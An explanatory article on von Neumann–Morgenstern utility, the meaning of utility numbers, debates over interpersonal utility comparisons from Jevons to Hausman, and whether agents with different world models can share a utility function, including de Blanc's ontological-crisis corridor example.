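# Whether utility can be compared or shared between agents, and what could replace utility theory

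## What is a utility function, and what do its numbers mean?

A utility function represents one agent's preferences by assigning higher numbers to the outcomes the agent prefers. Economists use utility functions to model buyers and sellers, game theorists use them to model players, and philosophers use them to study what rational choice requires. The agent is usually a person, but it can be anything able to deliberate and act. Scholars have long disagreed about whether one agent's numbers can be meaningfully compared with another's, and the answer depends a good deal on how the numbers are obtained.

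Jeremy Bentham and the utilitarians after him used "utility" to mean something like happiness, a quantity that a government could in principle add up over its citizens. Economists later came to distrust that quantity. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, describes how they rebuilt their subject on preferences alone in the 1930s and 1940s. This had apparently got rid of utility for good, but the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern revived it almost at once for the study of risk and games. They kept the name, but their utility was different from Bentham's happiness. The revival took time to spread. According to *On the notion of measurable utility* (2023), a paper on the mathematics of utility scales, the mainstream view in 1950 was still that only the order of a person's preferences counts, and economists who held it refused to compare one person's welfare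 with another's.

### Preferences without numbers

Suppose an agent, Ana, faces three possible outcomes: she gets coffee, tea, or water. For any two outcomes A and B, A ≽ B means that Ana regards A as at least as good as B. If A ≽ B holds but B ≽ A does not, she strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B. If both hold, she is indifferent between them, written A ~ B.

Suppose Ana prefers coffee to tea and tea to water. Any three numbers in decreasing order, such as 3, 2 and 1 or 1000, 2 and −5, can represent her preferences. A function that assigns such numbers to the outcomes is called an ordinal utility function, because it records only their order. With finitely many outcomes, such a function exists exactly when the agent can rank every pair and her rankings never form a cycle.

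Ordinal numbers are not enough when Ana faces risk, because their averages depend on which numbers we happen to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. One gamble gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. If we relabel the 5 as a 10, the order of the four outcomes stays the same, so the new numbers represent Ana's preferences over them equally well. But the averages are now 3 and 5, so the second gamble looks better. Ranking gambles by their averages therefore requires a cardinal utility function, in which the relative sizes of the gaps between numbers are also meaningful.

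### Lotteries and the four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern got that information from the gambles themselves. A lottery is a set of outcomes with probabilities that add up to 1. A sure cup of tea is a lottery that gives tea with probability 1. The mixture pL + (1−p)M means playing lottery L with probability p and lottery M otherwise. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) works through an example, adapted here to use drinks as prizes. L gives coffee with probability 0.7 and tea with 0.3. M gives coffee with probability 0.2, tea with 0.3 and water with 0.5. Playing L with probability 0.6 and M with 0.4 gives overall chances of 0.5 for coffee, 0.3 for tea and 0.2 for water. The theory treats this two-stage gamble as identical to a one-stage gamble with those chances.

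The axioms are conditions on how an agent ranks lotteries. For any lotteries L, M and N:

- Completeness: L ≽ M or M ≽ L (or both).
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, then there is a probability p for which M ~ pL + (1−p)N.
- Independence: for any p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N.

Completeness requires that Ana never find two options incomparable. How demanding that is depends on what a preference is. Many economists take preferences to be just choices, and on that view Ana satisfies completeness automatically, since she will end up picking something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, which leaves open whether she must have a view on how, say, two more people learning to read compares with two more people living to sixty.

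Continuity means that an agent will risk any outcome, however bad, for the sake of a gain if the chance of the bad outcome is small enough. It implies, for example, that people would accept some small chance of death for $10. People often object to this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, which carries some chance of death.

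The independence axiom says that a preference between two lotteries should not depend on what they have in common. If Ana prefers coffee to tea, she should prefer a coin flip between coffee and water to a coin flip between tea and water, because the chance of water is the same in both. The "if and only if" in the axiom means that mixing two options with the same third one can neither reverse a strict preference nor turn it into indifference. If the axiom ruled out only reversals, Ana could prefer sure coffee to everything else and yet be indifferent between a 99% chance of coffee and a 1% chance of it, with water otherwise. No averaging of numbers could represent those preferences. Li rules this out by stating the axiom separately for strict preference and for indifference, which is equivalent to the two-way version. Philosophers and economists dispute whether rationality requires all four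 axioms, and much of the criticism is directed at completeness and independence.

The theorem comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, a book that first appeared in 1944. Let the expected utility of a lottery be the average of the numbers that a function u gives to its outcomes, with each number weighted by the outcome's probability:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

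For a finite set of outcomes, an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). An agent that satisfies the axioms therefore chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of u. Ana can choose this way without calculating anything or having heard of utility. The mathematics is not disputed, and Li reports a version of the proof that the proof assistant Lean 4 has checked line by line.

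The theorem takes the probabilities as known, as in a casino. In 1954, Leonard Savage gave a longer list of axioms for agents who have to estimate the probabilities themselves. From the preferences of an agent who satisfies these axioms, he derived both a utility function and a set of probabilities that represent the agent's beliefs. The utility numbers can be interpreted in the same way as in the simpler theorem, so the drinks example applies to both.

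### One agent, three drinks

To find Ana's utility function, we first assign 1 to the best drink, coffee, and 0 to the worst, water. Both numbers are arbitrary. We then offer her a choice between tea for certain and a lottery that gives coffee with probability p and water otherwise. She chooses the tea at p = 0.5 and the lottery at p = 0.95, so by continuity she is indifferent at some probability in between. Suppose it is 0.8. The lottery's expected utility is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and since tea is exactly as good, u(tea) = 0.8. The method goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926.

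We can use Ana's utility of 0.8 for tea to work out what she should choose in cases nobody has asked her about. Suppose lottery X gives coffee or water with equal probability, and lottery Y gives tea with probability 0.6 and water otherwise. EU(X) is 0.5 and EU(Y) is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so she should choose X.

The axioms explain why. Tea is exactly as good to Ana as an 80% chance of coffee and a 20% chance of water, so by independence she can swap the tea in Y for that lottery without making Y better or worse. Y then becomes a 48% chance of coffee and a 52% chance of water. X is a 50% chance of each, so she prefers X because it gives her a higher chance of coffee, which she prefers to water. The general proof, for finitely many outcomes, works the same way. It replaces every outcome with an equally good mixture of the best and worst outcomes, reduces each lottery to a single chance of the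 best outcome, and ranks the lotteries by that chance. Ana's utility numbers are these chances of getting coffee, her best outcome.

### What survives a change of scale

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by a positive constant a and add any constant b, which is called a positive affine transformation, the new function au + b represents the same preferences. The probabilities in a lottery L add up to 1, so the expected value of au + b is a × EU(L) + b. Because a is positive, the lotteries stay in the same order. With a = 4 and b = 1, the utilities of coffee, tea and water become 5, 4.2 and 1. Lottery X now scores 3 and Y scores 2.92, so Ana still takes X.

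No other kind of change preserves every preference between gambles. Squaring the original numbers gives 1, 0.64 and 0, which keeps the drinks in order. But Ana prefers tea to a 70% chance of coffee (0.8 against 0.7), and the squared numbers reverse that preference (0.64 against 0.7). An ordinal function can be changed in any way that keeps the outcomes in order, but a VNM utility function allows only positive affine changes, which is why textbooks such as *Game Theory* (2015) call it cardinal. Because these changes are allowed, anyone can rescale a VNM function to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the worst outcome's number from every outcome's number and dividing the results by the range.

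Temperature scales work the same way. *Terminology suggestion*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, proposes saying "degrees utility" instead of "utils", because "utils" sounds like an amount of something that can be accumulated or doubled. Whether one temperature is double another depends on the scale: 30 °C is twice 15 °C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 86 and 59. Temperature does have an absolute zero, as the post concedes, but the VNM axioms don't supply one for utility.

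A quantity means something, then, only if it comes out the same on every permissible scale. For Ana's drinks:

| Quantity | Scale 0 to 1 | Scale 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| u(coffee) | 1 | 5 |
| u(coffee) ÷ u(tea) | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| u(coffee) − u(tea) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| (u(coffee) − u(tea)) ÷ (u(tea) − u(water)) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Only the ratio of differences in utility stays the same, and it corresponds to which gambles Ana accepts. She will trade a cup of tea for a gamble between coffee and water only if coffee is at least four times as likely as water.

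One commenter under the LessWrong post objected that people add utilities all the time, since expected utility is itself a sum. The reply was that the weights in that sum always total 1. If x and y are two of Ana's utilities, (x + y)/2 and 2x − y are also valid utilities, because their weights total 1 and each result therefore contains the constant b exactly once. The sum x + y contains it twice, so it is not on the same scale as Ana's other utilities.

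A better objection in the same thread was that "degrees utility" still hides the problem of other agents. Everyone who reads a Celsius thermometer uses the same zero and the same degree, but each agent's utility function has its own zero and unit. For example, Ana's numbers are 1 for coffee and 0.8 for tea, Ben's are 1 for coffee, 0.5 for tea and 0 for water, and there is one cup of coffee left and one of tea. The total is 1.5 if Ana gets the coffee and 1.8 if Ben does, so Ben should apparently have it. Multiplying Ana's numbers by ten changes nothing about her choices, but the totals become 10.5 and 9, and the coffee goes to Ana. Keeping both agents on a scale from 0 to 1 would prevent this reversal, but it requires a decision to treat Ana's range and Ben's as equal. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) opens with a 1957 remark by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa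 that we seem to have no "outside thing" against which to measure both people's units.

### Three things called utility

So far, utility has meant numbers that represent an agent's choices by reproducing how it ranks lotteries. People also use the word for the strength of a desire, and for welfare, meaning how well an agent's life goes for it. The theorem establishes utility only in the first sense. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged this when they wrote that they had practically defined numerical utility as the thing whose expected value it is legitimate to take.

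Choices between lotteries depend on both how much someone wants each outcome and how cautious they are, and the theorem gives no way to separate the two. A utility of 0.8 for tea therefore doesn't show that Ana wants tea nearly as much as she wants coffee, though she may. Suppose Carla wants tea only half as much as coffee, in whatever sense that is true of anyone, and also dislikes taking chances. She too might keep her tea until the chance of coffee reached 80%, and her VNM function for the three drinks would then be identical to Ana's.

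The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and presents the theorem as a way of measuring how strongly a rational agent prefers one sure thing to another. That reading requires an added premise, that a rational agent values a gamble at the average of how much she desires its prizes. The premise may be right, but it is not among the four axioms, and Carla satisfies all four without it. Another encyclopedia entry, *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern*, takes the stricter view that VNM utility is cardinal only with respect to the probabilities in lotteries, which seems to be as far as the proof goes. One could still try to measure intensity of desire another way, and the French economist Maurice Allais argued that economics needs such a notion, but *On the notion of measurable utility* finds the concept still vague.

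Utility is even further from welfare. Ana's preferences can be about anything, including things that do her no good. She may prefer to give a kidney to a stranger, or to have another cigarette, and her utility function will assign the higher number to whichever option she prefers, regardless of how it affects her. Caradonna and Raines, who think they can put different people's utilities into a common unit, say explicitly that they are not claiming to capture what anyone feels.

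Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated the different senses of utility as the same when it was convenient. To develop the theory of games, they assumed that every participant wants money, and that money is identical, even in quantity, to whatever satisfaction each participant wants. They called this standpoint "mainly opportunistic". On that assumption, a dollar is one unit of utility for everyone, so the problem of comparing Ana's utility with Ben's does not arise.

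## Why might comparing two agents' utilities be meaningless?

If a dollar isn't worth the same to everyone, comparing Ana's utility with Ben's needs some other basis, and many economists and philosophers have argued that there isn't one. Some of their arguments show only that people's choices don't settle the comparison, while others, if they work, show that there is nothing to compare.

### Doubling one child's numbers

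*Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons* (Rossi, 2006) borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Two children, Adam and Eve, have to agree on one can of soup for lunch. Adam loves clam chowder and finds tomatoes repulsive. Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and is indifferent to chowder.

Suppose we represent Adam's preferences by 4 for chowder and 1 for tomato soup, and Eve's by 2 for chowder and 4 for tomato soup. Chowder then has a total of 6 and tomato soup a total of 5. As with Ana's numbers for the drinks, we are free to double Eve's, which makes the totals 8 and 9, so tomato soup now has the higher total. The table also shows the effect of adding 10 to both of Adam's numbers, and of using a different rule, which picks the lunch that gives the worse-off child the higher number.

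| Numbers | Chowder (Adam, Eve) | Tomato soup (Adam, Eve) | Larger total | Higher minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 2 | 1, 4 | Chowder (6 to 5) | Chowder (2 to 1) |
| Eve's doubled | 4, 4 | 1, 8 | Tomato soup (9 to 8) | Chowder (4 to 1) |
| Adam's plus 10 | 14, 2 | 11, 4 | Chowder (16 to 15) | Tomato soup (4 to 2) |

Utilitarians choose the larger total, and for that they need unit comparisons. They have to know whether Adam's gain from having chowder instead of tomato soup is larger than Eve's loss. They don't have to know which child is at the higher level, which is why adding 10 to Adam's numbers makes no difference to them. The other rule is maximin, best known from the philosopher John Rawls. It needs level comparisons, because it depends on whether Adam with tomato soup is worse off than Eve with chowder, and not on how large anyone's gain is. (Rawls himself applied it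 to goods such as income and liberties, which are easier to compare than utilities.)

*Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) adds a third kind of comparison. If zero utility marks a real dividing line, such as the one between pleasure and pain, we can ask who is above it and who is below, even if we can't compare two people on the same side.

The doubling argument shows that two agents' preferences, even over every possible lottery, don't determine any of these comparisons. It leaves open whether the agents' utilities have a common measure that their choices don't reveal. Suppose someone measures one plank as 6 and another as 2, using a different unknown unit for each. We can't tell from those numbers whether one plank is longer, but we can find out by laying the planks side by side.

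### Other minds

In 1871 the economist William Stanley Jevons gave a reason to think that we could never find one. In a passage that List quotes, Jevons supposed that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another. If the ratio were the same in all directions, nobody could ever discover the difference, because a person acts by weighing her motives against each other, and multiplying them all by a thousand doesn't change which ones outweigh the others. He concluded that "Every mind is thus inscrutable to every other mind". Mathematically, this multiplication is the same kind of change as doubling Eve's numbers, but Jevons took it to describe a real difference between two minds, not just a change of notation.

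Lionel Robbins wrote in 1932 that there is "no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people", and he made this argument famous by using it against a popular case for redistribution. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* describes that case, which A. C. Pigou and other economists made from the premise that the more money a man has, the less an extra dollar is worth to him. They inferred that a dollar is worth less to a rich man than to a poor man, and that a progressive income tax therefore raises total utility. But the premise only compares one man's utility at different incomes, so it doesn't show how much a dollar is worth to one man compared with another. If the rich man feels satisfaction a thousand times more intensely, his last dollar may be worth more to him than the poor man's is to the poor man.

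In 1938 Robbins told a story about a Brahmin who rejected Bentham's system because he claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he could think of no scientific demonstration that would prove him wrong. He did not conclude that everyone should stop making such comparisons. Pivato (2010) points out in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that Robbins regarded them as "purely normative" and still gave normative analysis an important role in economics.

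Kenneth Arrow went further in 1951, writing that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". His impossibility theorem assumes this. It concerns rules for turning individual utilities into a group ranking of three or more options. Arrow wanted a rule that works for any combination of individual utilities, follows any unanimous preference, ranks two options only by people's utilities for those two, and has no dictator. No rule can meet all four conditions without comparing utilities between people. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's cardinal utilities don't help, because they can't be compared between people either.

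List reports that being able to compare levels, units, or even just positions relative to a common zero would be enough to make such a rule possible. Social choice theorists can also avoid the theorem in other ways, such as dropping one of its conditions. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023), Baccelli reports that they generally believe comparisons aren't strictly necessary, but he defends a revised version of the claim that they are.

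Jevons's argument doesn't establish Arrow's conclusion. Jevons argues that we cannot know how two people's utilities compare, but he assumes that there is a fact to know, since one mind might really be a thousand times more susceptible than the other. Arrow denies that there is any such fact. Getting to his conclusion requires another premise, for example that a claim has no meaning if no possible evidence could settle it. Few philosophers now accept that principle in its general form. The number of dinosaurs alive at a given moment was either odd or even, though the evidence is gone. A defender of Arrow could reply that an observer at the time could have counted the dinosaurs, whereas no observer could ever detect Jevons's factor of a thousand. The two sides disagree about whether that difference matters.

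Access to other minds might not solve the problem of comparing utilities. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* attributes the problem to the existence of different subjects, not to the inaccessibility of their minds. If utility were like a fever, a device could measure it as a thermometer does, but then there would have been no problem to begin with. This argument seems right if utility is just a representation of preferences. Someone who could read all of Adam's and Eve's thoughts would know everything about what each prefers, but would still have to decide how many of Eve's units count as one of Adam's. It is less clearly right if utility is a feeling, because the mind reader might then notice that one person's feeling is stronger.

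A common reply to all these arguments is that people compare utilities all the time. The economist I. M. D. Little, whom Narens and Luce (1983) quote against Jevons, thought nobody could deny this. Jeffrey's children, for example, agree that Adam's preference for chowder is stronger than Eve's preference for tomato soup, so they open the chowder. Rossi answers that this shows only that the children believe their preferences are comparable. People might make such comparisons fluently and still be mistaken, because there might be no fact about whose preference is stronger. A sceptic should still explain why the children agree so easily.

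### How much could evidence settle?

List asks what we could conclude with far better evidence than we are ever likely to get. He uses "utility" to mean a kind of welfare that a person experiences and others can only infer. He counts a comparison as empirically meaningful only if the evidence determines it, that is, logically implies it. A comparison is underdetermined if the evidence fits both it and a rival. It is also indeterminate if no independent fact settles which of the two is correct. This distinction states the difference between Jevons and Arrow more exactly.

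If we know only how everyone ranks every option, each person's utilities are fixed only up to their order, so we can't compare them between people. If we also know how everyone ranks every lottery, each person has a cardinal scale, but nothing connects the scales. Comparisons therefore remain underdetermined, despite the hope, which Sevilla (2009) describes in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence between mind*, that choices over goods and gambles could get us around the problem of other minds.

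List then adds observable signs of utility, such as facial expressions, heart rate, brain activity, or how readily someone picks one option over another. Imagine a scanner whose reading rises by 30 when Adam gets chowder instead of tomato soup, and falls by 20 when Eve does. Adam seems to gain more than Eve loses, but the readings fit equally well with a theory in which Eve's utilities are ten times larger than we thought and her brain produces a tenth of the response for each unit.

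To exclude that theory, we have to assume that everyone converts utility into observable signs in the same way, which the evidence doesn't establish. Under that assumption, signs that track levels of utility let us compare levels between agents, and signs that track gains let us compare units. A sign that only distinguishes good states from bad ones lets us tell who is above zero.

One could hold that the principle is true, perhaps because feelings depend on brain states in the same way in everyone. The economist John Harsanyi defended it in 1955 as good scientific method, arguing that if two people behave alike in every observable respect, we have no reason to suppose that they differ in some hidden way. A sceptic could answer that we have no scientific reason to suppose that they are the same, either.

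Rossi disagrees with Harsanyi, noting that simplicity may be a reason to prefer a theory without being evidence that it is true. He also argues that assuming comparability explains nothing extra, because what Adam prefers, and how strongly he prefers it relative to other things he wants, already explains his behaviour. The comparability of his preferences with Eve's has no effect on what he does.

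That last point seems too quick. Being comparable doesn't cause anything in the case of mass either, but we can compare the masses of two stones because mass is a single quantity that both stones have. We can compare strengths of preference in the same way only if strength of preference is also a single quantity, rather than just a relation among one person's motives. Harsanyi's method depends on this being true. It also doesn't specify which signs to use. If Eve's parents brought her up not to complain, her face and her heart rate may indicate different degrees of dislike for the chowder, in which case the conversion can't be the same for everyone on both measures.

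*Weighted Utilitarianism Edgeworth and the Market* discusses another principle one could add, which counts each just-noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can detect, as one unit of utility for everyone. Utilities then become almost unique, and comparisons between people become meaningful. But someone who detects finer differences gets more units from the same change, and so counts for more. The paper claims only that the rule answers the charge of meaninglessness, not that it is morally attractive.

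List's other approach is to pick two conditions that we regard as morally significant, such as severe deprivation and having everything one could consume, and stipulate that each gives everyone the same utility. This requires no signs of utility. If we know people's preferences over lotteries, the two fixed points determine every comparison of levels and units. List acknowledges that the stipulation is a value judgement, but he thinks it need not be arbitrary.

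List models this on the philosopher W. V. Quine's work on translation. Suppose a speaker of an unknown language says "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. We would translate it as "Rabbit!", but "Undetached rabbit part!" fits everything we observe just as well, if we adjust the rest of our translation to match. Quine thought that no evidence could decide between them and that there was no further fact to find. Translation is still possible, because people have conventions for choosing among the translations that fit. List concludes that comparisons of utility can likewise be underdetermined, or even indeterminate, without being impossible.

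This is a good answer to anyone who infers that comparisons are impossible just because the evidence doesn't determine them. But it would not have helped Robbins with the Brahmin, who could accept all the evidence and still use a different convention. We could say at most that his method or his values were bad.

Donald Davidson, who had hinted at the parallel with translation before List, argued in 1986 for the stronger conclusion that finding out what people prefer already involves comparing them. Economists usually treat comparison as a later step, in which we look for a common scale once we know each person's preferences. In Davidson's view, to work out that Adam wants chowder, we have to interpret his words and movements, and we can do this only by assuming that he mostly believes and values what we would in his place. Our own values therefore serve as a common standard from the start.

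On this view, we misinterpret Adam if we say he is exactly like Eve but feels everything a thousand times more strongly. Davidson also held that there are no facts about what a person thinks or wants beyond what a good interpreter could discover. People who believe in such facts will reject this. Even if Davidson is right, interpreting Adam as broadly similar to us doesn't seem to determine whether his gain is 1.2 or 1.6 times Eve's loss.

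Different observers might reasonably give different figures, and it is hard to combine them. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, proves that under mild conditions, if the observers compare only levels and differences, the only way to get a single answer is to adopt one observer's view and ignore the rest. If their comparisons also support ratios, so that it makes sense to say that Adam has twice Eve's utility, their figures can be combined by raising each observer's figure to an exponent set for that observer and multiplying the results.

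### Rough comparisons

Comparing utilities may not require exact figures. In 1970, Amartya Sen wrote that Nero's gain from the burning of Rome obviously could not have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans, even though nobody can say precisely how Nero's utility compares with anyone else's. He proposed using a range of possible exchange rates between people's units of utility and ranking one option above another only if its total utility is larger at every rate in the range.

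In the original soup example, Adam gains 3 of his units from chowder and Eve loses 2 of hers, so chowder is better if one of Eve's units is worth less than 1.5 of Adam's. If we know only that one of Eve's units is worth between 0.5 and 1.2 of Adam's, we should open the chowder. If it could be worth anything from 0.5 to 2, the method gives no answer.

Sen's method works much better in Nero's case. Suppose he gains one of his units and a million Romans each lose one of theirs. The fire increases total utility only if Nero's unit is worth more than a million times a typical Roman's, and Jevons's factor of a thousand is far too small for that. Under the Pareto criterion, the usual economist's test, a change is an improvement only if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Preventing the fire fails this test because it would make Nero worse off. Sen's method leaves some options unranked,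 but it ranks many more than the Pareto criterion does.

Pivato develops the idea that we can make some comparisons of well-being even if we can't make others, without assuming that anyone has a cardinal utility function. In one example, Zara and her family are safe and healthy while Juan and his are in a concentration camp, and it would be strange to deny that Zara is better off. If their circumstances were similar, we might be unable to say who was better off. Many policy decisions, such as whether to pay for disaster relief or quarantine a few people to stop a deadly plague, require only the easy comparisons.

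He also points out that people routinely compare themselves with their past and future selves. Someone who takes up meditation, or decides to avoid an addictive drug, is choosing between futures in which she would have different desires and feelings. If she can judge which of those future selves would be better off, Pivato sees no reason why she couldn't make similar judgements about others. This inference is not completely secure, because she remembers her own past feelings but has no such access to Juan's. A strict sceptic could also say that even comparing remembered feelings with present ones is guesswork.

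*Non-parametric well-being comparisons* (Decancq and Nys, 2018) compares people's well-being using a rule that leaves some pairs unranked. It uses a survey of 2,260 people in the United States about combinations of consumption and health. Under the rule, Zara is better off than Juan if every combination she considers at least as good as her own situation is one that Juan would prefer to his. The rule requires no utility numbers, but it treats consumption and health as a measure that applies to both of them.

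All of these methods need some limit on how different people can be. Preferences alone don't supply one, so Nero could insist that one unit of his utility is worth two million of anyone else's. Sen's proposal therefore doesn't refute Jevons, but it does show that we can draw many useful conclusions without an exact exchange rate, using a much weaker assumption that few people would reject. Economists seem divided on what to assume. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* says that most accept Robbins's position, while Adler, in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, notes that many subfields now accept comparisons, particularly those that rank policies by a formula applied to everyone's utilities.

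### Hausman and the utility monster

The philosopher Daniel Hausman made a different kind of argument in 1995. He was not worried about access to other minds. He asked what we would be comparing if welfare consisted in the satisfaction of preferences, as many economists assume, and concluded that welfare must be something else. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a reply to Hausman's paper of the same name, sets out the argument as three premises:

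1. The only way to compare how well two people's preferences are satisfied is to give everyone 1 at the top of their utility function and 0 at the bottom.
2. This rule is unfair.
3. A conception of welfare is untenable if it doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons.

Hausman concentrates on the first premise. He counts a preference as satisfied when things are as the agent prefers, whether or not she feels satisfied. A utility number is therefore only a position in her ranking, not an amount of anything she has. To compare Ira with Jill, we have to ask who is higher in their own ranking.

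If two people's preference rankings are merely ordinal, there is usually no answer to whose situation ranks higher on their own scale. Counting the alternatives above and below each person's situation doesn't help, because the count depends on how finely we divide the alternatives, and once we include lotteries there are infinitely many in both directions. Even a finite count would depend on irrelevant facts, such as how many alternatives a person happens to have thought of. We can only tell whether a situation is at the top of someone's ranking, at the bottom, or somewhere in between.

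Cardinal utility helps us compare people only if the scale has a top and a bottom, because otherwise everyone is infinitely far from both ends. With both ends, we can say that Jill is, for example, 80% of the way up her scale. Hausman argues that we must also treat Ira's bottom and Jill's bottom as equal, because at the bottom none of their preferences are satisfied, so neither can have less satisfaction than the other. He thinks that if we feel Jill's worst outcome might still be worse than Ira's, we are relying on some other idea of welfare, such as how much she suffers.

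He supports this with a case in which Jill, at the bottom of her preference ranking, comes to have exactly Ira's preferences and is still at the bottom. Her preferences are satisfied to the same extent as before, so according to the theory her welfare hasn't changed, and she is now in the same position as Ira. If the two bottoms had originally been at different levels, her welfare would have changed, which contradicts the theory.

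This rule has odd consequences. Suppose Jill's worst conceivable outcome has a utility of 0, her best has 10 and her actual life has 8, so she scores 0.8. Then she reads a novel and imagines a bliss to which she would give a utility of 20. Her score drops to 0.4, though nothing else in her life has changed and she makes the same choices among the old options. In general, people count as worse off if they can imagine great happiness and better off if they can imagine terrible misery. Hausman thinks that no other rule is available to someone who believes that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, so he rejects that belief instead of looking for a better rule.

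His argument also changes how we should think about the utility monster, which Robert Nozick introduced in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster gains far more utility from other people's sacrifices than they lose, so utilitarians would apparently have to give it everything. If utilities are ordinal, one gain can't be larger than another, even within one person's life, and the story makes no sense. If they are cardinal and everyone's scale runs from 0 to 1, the monster can gain at most 1, which is what one person loses by going from the top of the scale to the bottom, so its gain could never justify two sacrifices of that size.

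A utility monster that feeds on a whole population is therefore impossible if utility is the satisfaction of preferences. Nozick's story still seems to make sense, probably because we imagine a creature that feels much more intense pleasure than we do. Such a creature is a problem for utilitarians who want to maximise pleasure, but they may find some comfort in Jevons, since nobody could tell it from one that only claimed to be a monster.

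Weintraub thinks Hausman's arguments for the first premise fail. The claim about the bottom of the scale does seem open to doubt. If Jill is at the bottom, she prefers every alternative to what she has, but she could still be getting some of the things she wants, and two people at the bottom might differ in how many of those things they get. Hausman could answer that this is just counting desires, which is as arbitrary as counting alternatives.

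Weintraub also objects that the third premise, if correct, would undermine other plausible accounts of what is good for people. It seems to threaten the view that pleasure is what makes a life go well, for instance. If Jevons was right, we cannot compare two people's pleasures without adding an assumption, but it is not obvious why that should count against this view. In *Hedonism and Welfare Economics* (2010), Hausman later found the difficulties with measuring welfare by happiness serious enough that he advised welfare economists to keep using preference satisfaction as their measure, which they can do without believing that welfare consists in it.

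## Can two agents have the same utility function?

Harsanyi (2008) says in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that comparing utilities would pose no problem if everyone had the same utility function, because each of us could assume that other people would get as much utility from a given position in life as we would. But agents can share a goal and still want different things to happen, as when two rivals for a job each want to be hired.

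### Agreement about the world

Suppose Dan and Fay care only about what happens to their daughter, and they rank every outcome for her, and every lottery over those outcomes, in the same order. Any function that represents Dan's preferences then represents Fay's as well. If we measure their utilities separately we may get different numbers, but if Dan's utility is u, Fay's will be au + b for some positive a. Now give Dan's numbers a positive weight v and Fay's a positive weight w. The weighted total is

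vu + w(au + b) = (v + wa)u + wb

This is another positive affine transformation of u, so it ranks every option just as Dan and Fay do, whatever the weights. Doubling Eve's numbers changed which soup had the larger total, but doubling Fay's doesn't change the ranking. Dan and Fay never disagree about what to choose for their daughter, so we don't have to compare their utilities to find out what they would both choose. We still can't tell from their shared preferences whether Fay suffers more than Dan when the girl is ill.

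This kind of agreement requires more than ranking the outcomes in the same order. Ana and Ben rank the three drinks the same way, but Ben would give up his tea for a 65% chance of coffee and Ana would not. Agents with the same utility function may still make different choices because their beliefs differ. If Dan thinks an operation would probably cure their daughter and Fay thinks it would probably fail, they will disagree about whether to go ahead.

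### Agents with different concepts

Dan and Fay can rank outcomes alike only if they have the same outcomes to rank. Two agents may describe the world so differently that no outcome appears in both descriptions, so their utility functions have no common domain. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied this problem for a single agent that replaces its model of the world, or ontology, with a better one. In one of his examples, the agent starts with classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its utility function no longer gives a number to anything in its model.

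To keep the goal, someone has to supply a translation φ that turns each new state into a set of probabilities over old states. If U is the utility function on the old states, the new utility function is U ∘ φ, which applies φ to a new state and then takes the average of U weighted by those probabilities.

De Blanc tested a method for finding φ using an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, then discovers it has five. Its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The method looks for a pair of translations between the old and new models, one in each direction, that make their predictions about the agent's movements and observations match as closely as possible. A computer search from random starting points found several candidates. The best of ten runs matched the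 new ends with the old ends, the new second place with the old second and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle place almost equally between the old second and third places. The agent's goal was still to stand at the right-hand end, as expected.

Other goals don't translate as exactly. Suppose one agent has the four-place model and another has the five-place model, and both think each step to the right is an equal improvement. The first agent's utilities are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the second's are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. To tell whether these are the same utility function, we have to translate one of them into the other agent's model. The table uses de Blanc's translation and a simpler one that stretches the short corridor evenly to the length of the long one.

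| Place in the long corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second agent's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| First agent's, by de Blanc's translation | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| First agent's, by even stretching | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 |

With even stretching, the first agent's utilities are three quarters of the second's, so the agents have the same utility function. With de Blanc's translation, their utility functions differ, because the second agent is indifferent between place 2 for certain and a coin flip between places 1 and 3, while the first agent prefers place 2, by 1 to 0.75. De Blanc's method counts against even stretching, which treats an agent in place 2 as having a 25% chance of being at the left end, where it would see something different. But the method is based on how well translations predict, and it isn't obvious that the best predictor should also determine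 what an agent values.

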